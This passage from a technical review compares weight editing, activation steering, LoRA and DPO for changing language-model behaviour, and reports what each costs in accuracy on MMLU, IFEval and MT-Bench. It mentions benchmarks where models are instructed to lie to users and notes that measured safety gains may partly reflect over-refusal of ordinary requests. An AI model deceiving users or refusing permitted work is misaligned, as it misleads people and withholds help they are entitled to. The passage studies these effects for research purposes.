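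Small effects can also add up across neurons and layers. In the mathematics example, if the up matrix gives the neuron a value of 0.5, the edit changes its contribution to the residual stream by 0.01 times its down column. Model Surgery edits 16,384 neurons. If all of them changed by this amount and their columns had equal lengths, the total change would be 164 column lengths if the columns all pointed the same way, but only about 1.3 if their directions were unrelated, because most of the changes would cancel. Each edited layer also changes the activations that reach the next one, so an input that was orthogonal to the probe in the original model may not stay orthogonal.

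Any remaining overlap has a larger effect at higher edit strengths. At a strength of 10, the gate value for the mathematics problem would rise from −3.0 to −1.0, and the neuron would stay mostly inactive. At a strength of 20, the gate value would reach 1.0, and the neuron would switch on for the mathematics problem too.

### A shared curve for weight updates, LoRA and steering

Xu and colleagues measured how damage grows with the strength of three kinds of change: a trained update to one down matrix, a LoRA update and a steering vector. They multiplied each finished change by many values of a factor $m$ on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B.

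For each prompt, they used one answer that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_p$ and $P_n$, the two measures are

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_p}{P_n}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_p + P_n}{1 - P_p - P_n}.$$

Suppose a change lowers the first answer's probability from 0.06 to 0.0095 and the second's from 0.02 to 0.0005. The first answer was 3 times as likely as the second and is now 19 times as likely, so preference rises from 1.10 to 2.94. But their combined probability falls from 8% to 1%, so utility falls from −2.44 to −4.60.

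All three methods produced similarly shaped curves. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near $m = 0$, where the model is almost unchanged, and declined in both directions.

Xu and colleagues suggest that normal activations occupy a limited region of the activation space, and that later layers work reliably only near that region. A small push changes the model's preference. A large one takes the activation out of the region, even if its direction has no connection with utility. They model utility as $\beta D(m) + b$, where

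$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the strength at which the activation comes closest to the normal region, and $L$ and $p$ control how quickly utility declines. These three values differ for positive and negative $m$. The fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But a formula with eight adjustable numbers could fit many smooth, hump-shaped curves, so the close fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

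The methods may also do different amounts of damage for the same change in behaviour, despite the similar shapes. The study did not include edits computed from a formula, and it measured the utility of answers to the steered prompts, not accuracy on unrelated tasks. A weight edit could push activations out of the normal region on toxic prompts while barely moving them on mathematics problems. That would fit the results of Model Surgery, where the edited model wrote some muddled continuations of hateful text but did almost as well as before on ordinary tests.

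### The cost of the honesty edit

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured the accuracy of five models on 2,000 MMLU questions after their honesty edit. They compared the edit with activation steering and a system prompt that tells the model to answer truthfully. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Unedited | Edit | Steering | Honesty prompt |
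|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | −8.4 | −8.3 | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 64.8% | −3.0 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Falcon3-3B | 52.3% | −2.6 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 36.0% | −2.2 | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.1% | −0.7 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Average | | −3.4 | −1.8 | −1.3 |

The accuracy loss on Llama-3.1-8B is far larger than sampling error, even though the edit stayed within the researchers' perplexity limit. Steering reduced that model's accuracy almost as much. On the other four models, the edit reduced accuracy by 2.1 points on average and steering reduced it by 0.2.

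The edit did more damage to instruction following. IFEval scores fell by an average of 6.2 points with the edit, 2.0 with steering and 0.3 with the prompt. The largest drop from the edit was on Phi-4-mini, from 65.4% to 53.4%. On four models, the edit also reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as fiction, by 8 to 29 points. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that the edit removes part of a shared mechanism for following orders of this kind, which is another case of overlap.

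On average, the edit also made the models more honest than steering or the prompt did, so the table compares changes of different sizes. For a fairer test, the researchers limited the loss of MMLU accuracy and chose new settings for every method within that limit. In LIARS' BENCH, models are instructed to deceive users about factual statements, and in AI Liar, they are instructed to lie in answer to general-knowledge questions. The next table shows the edit's average lead in honest answers over the best alternative for each model.

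| Limit on MMLU loss | LIARS' BENCH | AI Liar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 points | 4.8 points |
| 5 points | 9.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 2 points | 7.7 points | 6.5 points |

The edit kept its lead under both limits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 5-point limit increased its lead on LIARS' BENCH from 0.4 to 14.6 points. Both the edit and steering had exceeded that limit, and steering presumably lost more of its effect when researchers had to choose a gentler setting. These leads don't show how much honesty the edit itself lost. If a method had no acceptable setting for a model, the comparison used the unedited model's score, which could also enlarge the lead.

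Editing fewer weights slightly reduced the loss of accuracy. The edit changed 4% of the weights, but only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights were in channels with a positive contrast. Editing only those channels produced the same 85.0% of honest answers on LIARS' BENCH and lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 points instead of 3.4. On three models, editing roughly the first half of the layers gave 95% of the honesty gain from editing all of them, so a developer might be able to leave the later layers unedited.

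### Damage that MMLU misses

In their study of training-free methods, Si and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU and scores on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates written answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. They did not run these tests on weight editing, so the results for changes inside the model come from activation steering. The table shows some of the most extreme cases.

| Model | Method | MMLU | MT-Bench |
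|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | steering against bias | 63.8% → 72.2% | 8.95 → 1.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | steering against bias | 45.4% → 46.5% | 7.50 → 1.01 |
| Mistral-7B | steering aimed at sycophancy | 55.6% → 55.6% | 8.18 → 1.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | safety prompt (SAGE) | 63.8% → 23.3% | 8.95 → 9.73 |

Steering against bias raised Llama-3.1-70B's MMLU score by more than eight points but made its written answers nearly worthless. MMLU questions only require choosing one of four options, so a model can do well on them after losing the ability to write a coherent paragraph. The Mistral-7B result is less reliable. On three of the four models, the MMLU score was identical to three decimal places without steering and with each of two steering vectors, so the steering may not have been active during that test.

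The safety prompt had the opposite effect. It asks the model to judge whether a request is safe before answering, which may have disrupted short answers without removing any knowledge.

The format of a test can also hide losses. LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 23.7% on MMLU in this study, no better than guessing, but 46.0% in the tests by Wang and colleagues. A developer checking an edit therefore needs a knowledge test on which the original model scores well above chance, along with a test of longer written answers.

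### Building protection into an edit

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, make the protection of harmless inputs part of the calculation. Models often refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data, such as Bengali, than in English. The edit changes a small set of "safety neurons", whose activity differs sharply between harmful and harmless requests. It aims to make harmful requests in other languages activate these neurons as they do in English. The weight change $\Delta W$ minimises

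$$\lVert X_h\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert X_s\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2,$$

where $X_h$ holds the activations for harmful requests, $D$ is the change needed to match English and $X_s$ holds the activations for harmless requests. The middle term, called the utility anchor, penalises any effect on the harmless requests, and the last term penalises large weight changes. A formula gives the best solution of a chosen rank, without gradient training.

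Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (1, 1), a harmless one produces (0, 1), and a neuron's output should rise by 2 for the harmful request. The smallest change to the neuron's weights that does this is (1, 1), but it also raises the output by 1 for the harmless request. A change of (2, 0) has the same effect on the harmful request and none on the harmless one. If both requests produced the same activation, any weight change would shift both outputs equally.

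Liang and colleagues tested parts of the method on Llama-3.2-1B. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely. MGSM is a multilingual test of school mathematics, and M-MMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU.

| Version | Attack success | MGSM | M-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.27 | 18.58 | 26.54 |
| Anchor and "Regular" | 17.53 | 18.36 | 27.22 |
| "Regular" only | 17.25 | 11.02 | 26.02 |
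| Anchor only | 68.57 | 0.11 | 24.21 |

Adding the anchor preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical ability and barely changed its safety. The paper's text says safety gains were weaker without the anchor, which contradicts these figures. "Regular" probably refers to the penalty on large weight changes, which would explain the collapse in the last row. The anchor protects only activations similar to its harmless examples, so without a limit on size, the formula can make huge changes in other directions. The M-MMLU score barely changed because the unedited model already scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

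ToxEdit, a detoxification method, applies its edit only when it detects toxicity in the model's activations. If an edit lowers accuracy by 3 points when active and the detector wrongly triggers it on 2% of ordinary prompts, the average loss on those prompts is only 0.06 points. However, the model stays unedited whenever the detector misses toxicity. An edit that removes 90% of toxicity would remove only 81% if the detector missed a tenth of it. The detector also has to run alongside the model, so the change is no longer just a new set of weights.

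Training can include a similar safeguard. Xu and colleagues propose SPLIT, an objective that uses pairs of answers and trains the model to write both but prefer the one with the target concept. On Qwen-2.5-7B, LoRA's combined score for the concept, instruction following and fluency was 1.64 out of 2 with SPLIT, compared with 1.40 with the preference objective RePS. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the scores were nearly the same, at 1.64 with SPLIT and 1.65 with RePS.

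### Forgetting under LoRA, full fine-tuning and DPO

Training can erase abilities because an objective such as imitating example answers doesn't penalize lost accuracy on tasks that the examples leave out. Researchers call this forgetting, or an alignment tax when it results from training a model to be safe or helpful. DPO gives some protection because it compares the model with a reference copy, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do.

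Preference training doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy more than an edit does. Liang and colleagues compared their edit with MPO, which trains a model's preferences in other languages to be closer to its preferences in English. The next table shows their results averaged over seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The figures for unsafe answers are also averaged over six languages, with 313 harmful requests in each.

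| Method | Unsafe answers | Change in MGSM | Change in M-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | 86 → 53 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| MPO | 86 → 37 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| MPO and weight edit | 86 → 23 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

On average, MPO prevented more unsafe answers than the edit with a similar loss of accuracy, and using both worked best. Results differed widely between models. MPO raised MGSM scores by 6.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B and lowered them by 4.4 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. These tests didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gains could come from models refusing more requests of every kind.

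LoRA looks much worse in the toxicity and tone tests by Wang and colleagues, but not in their refusal test:

| Property | Likely training texts | Ability lost with LoRA | Ability lost with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | online comments | 13.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Tone | online comments | 15.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Refusal | answers to jailbreak prompts | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |

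The training text is a more likely cause of the collapse than LoRA itself, because LoRA didn't do similar damage in the refusal test. A model that learns to imitate short online comments may stop giving the worked solutions and exact answers that general tests require, whereas refusals at least resemble a chatbot's normal replies. But the refusal test also used a chat model and only 500 examples, which may explain part of the difference.

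The DPO baseline gives another reason to doubt that low-rank training caused the collapse. DPO lowered average ability by only 0.3 points in the toxicity test, and it probably used LoRA too, because Wang and colleagues list the same memory use for both, 38.1 GB. Training all of LLaMA2-7B's weights with a standard optimizer would take more than 50 GB at 16-bit precision, since the weights take up about 13 GB and each one also needs a gradient and two running averages. DPO's reference copy would add to that. If DPO did use LoRA, the objective and the examples caused the collapse, not the low-rank update.

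DPO can also damage a model when it makes larger changes. It did not reduce accuracy on the four larger models in the ProFS experiments, where its effect on toxicity was often small, but stronger DPO training by Yang and colleagues roughly doubled the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B.

There is less evidence on full fine-tuning. In the *Steer2Edit* tests, full fine-tuning often lowered accuracy sharply, but the safety training there used only refusals. LoRA's low rank limits how many directions training can change in each matrix, but not the size of those changes, so it reduces the risk of forgetting without removing it.

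A researcher could test whether poor settings caused LoRA's collapse by repeating the toxicity and tone tests with well-written answers in place of comments, or by scaling down the existing LoRA updates. If scaling them down restored most of the lost accuracy and preserved the change in behaviour, the original updates were too large.
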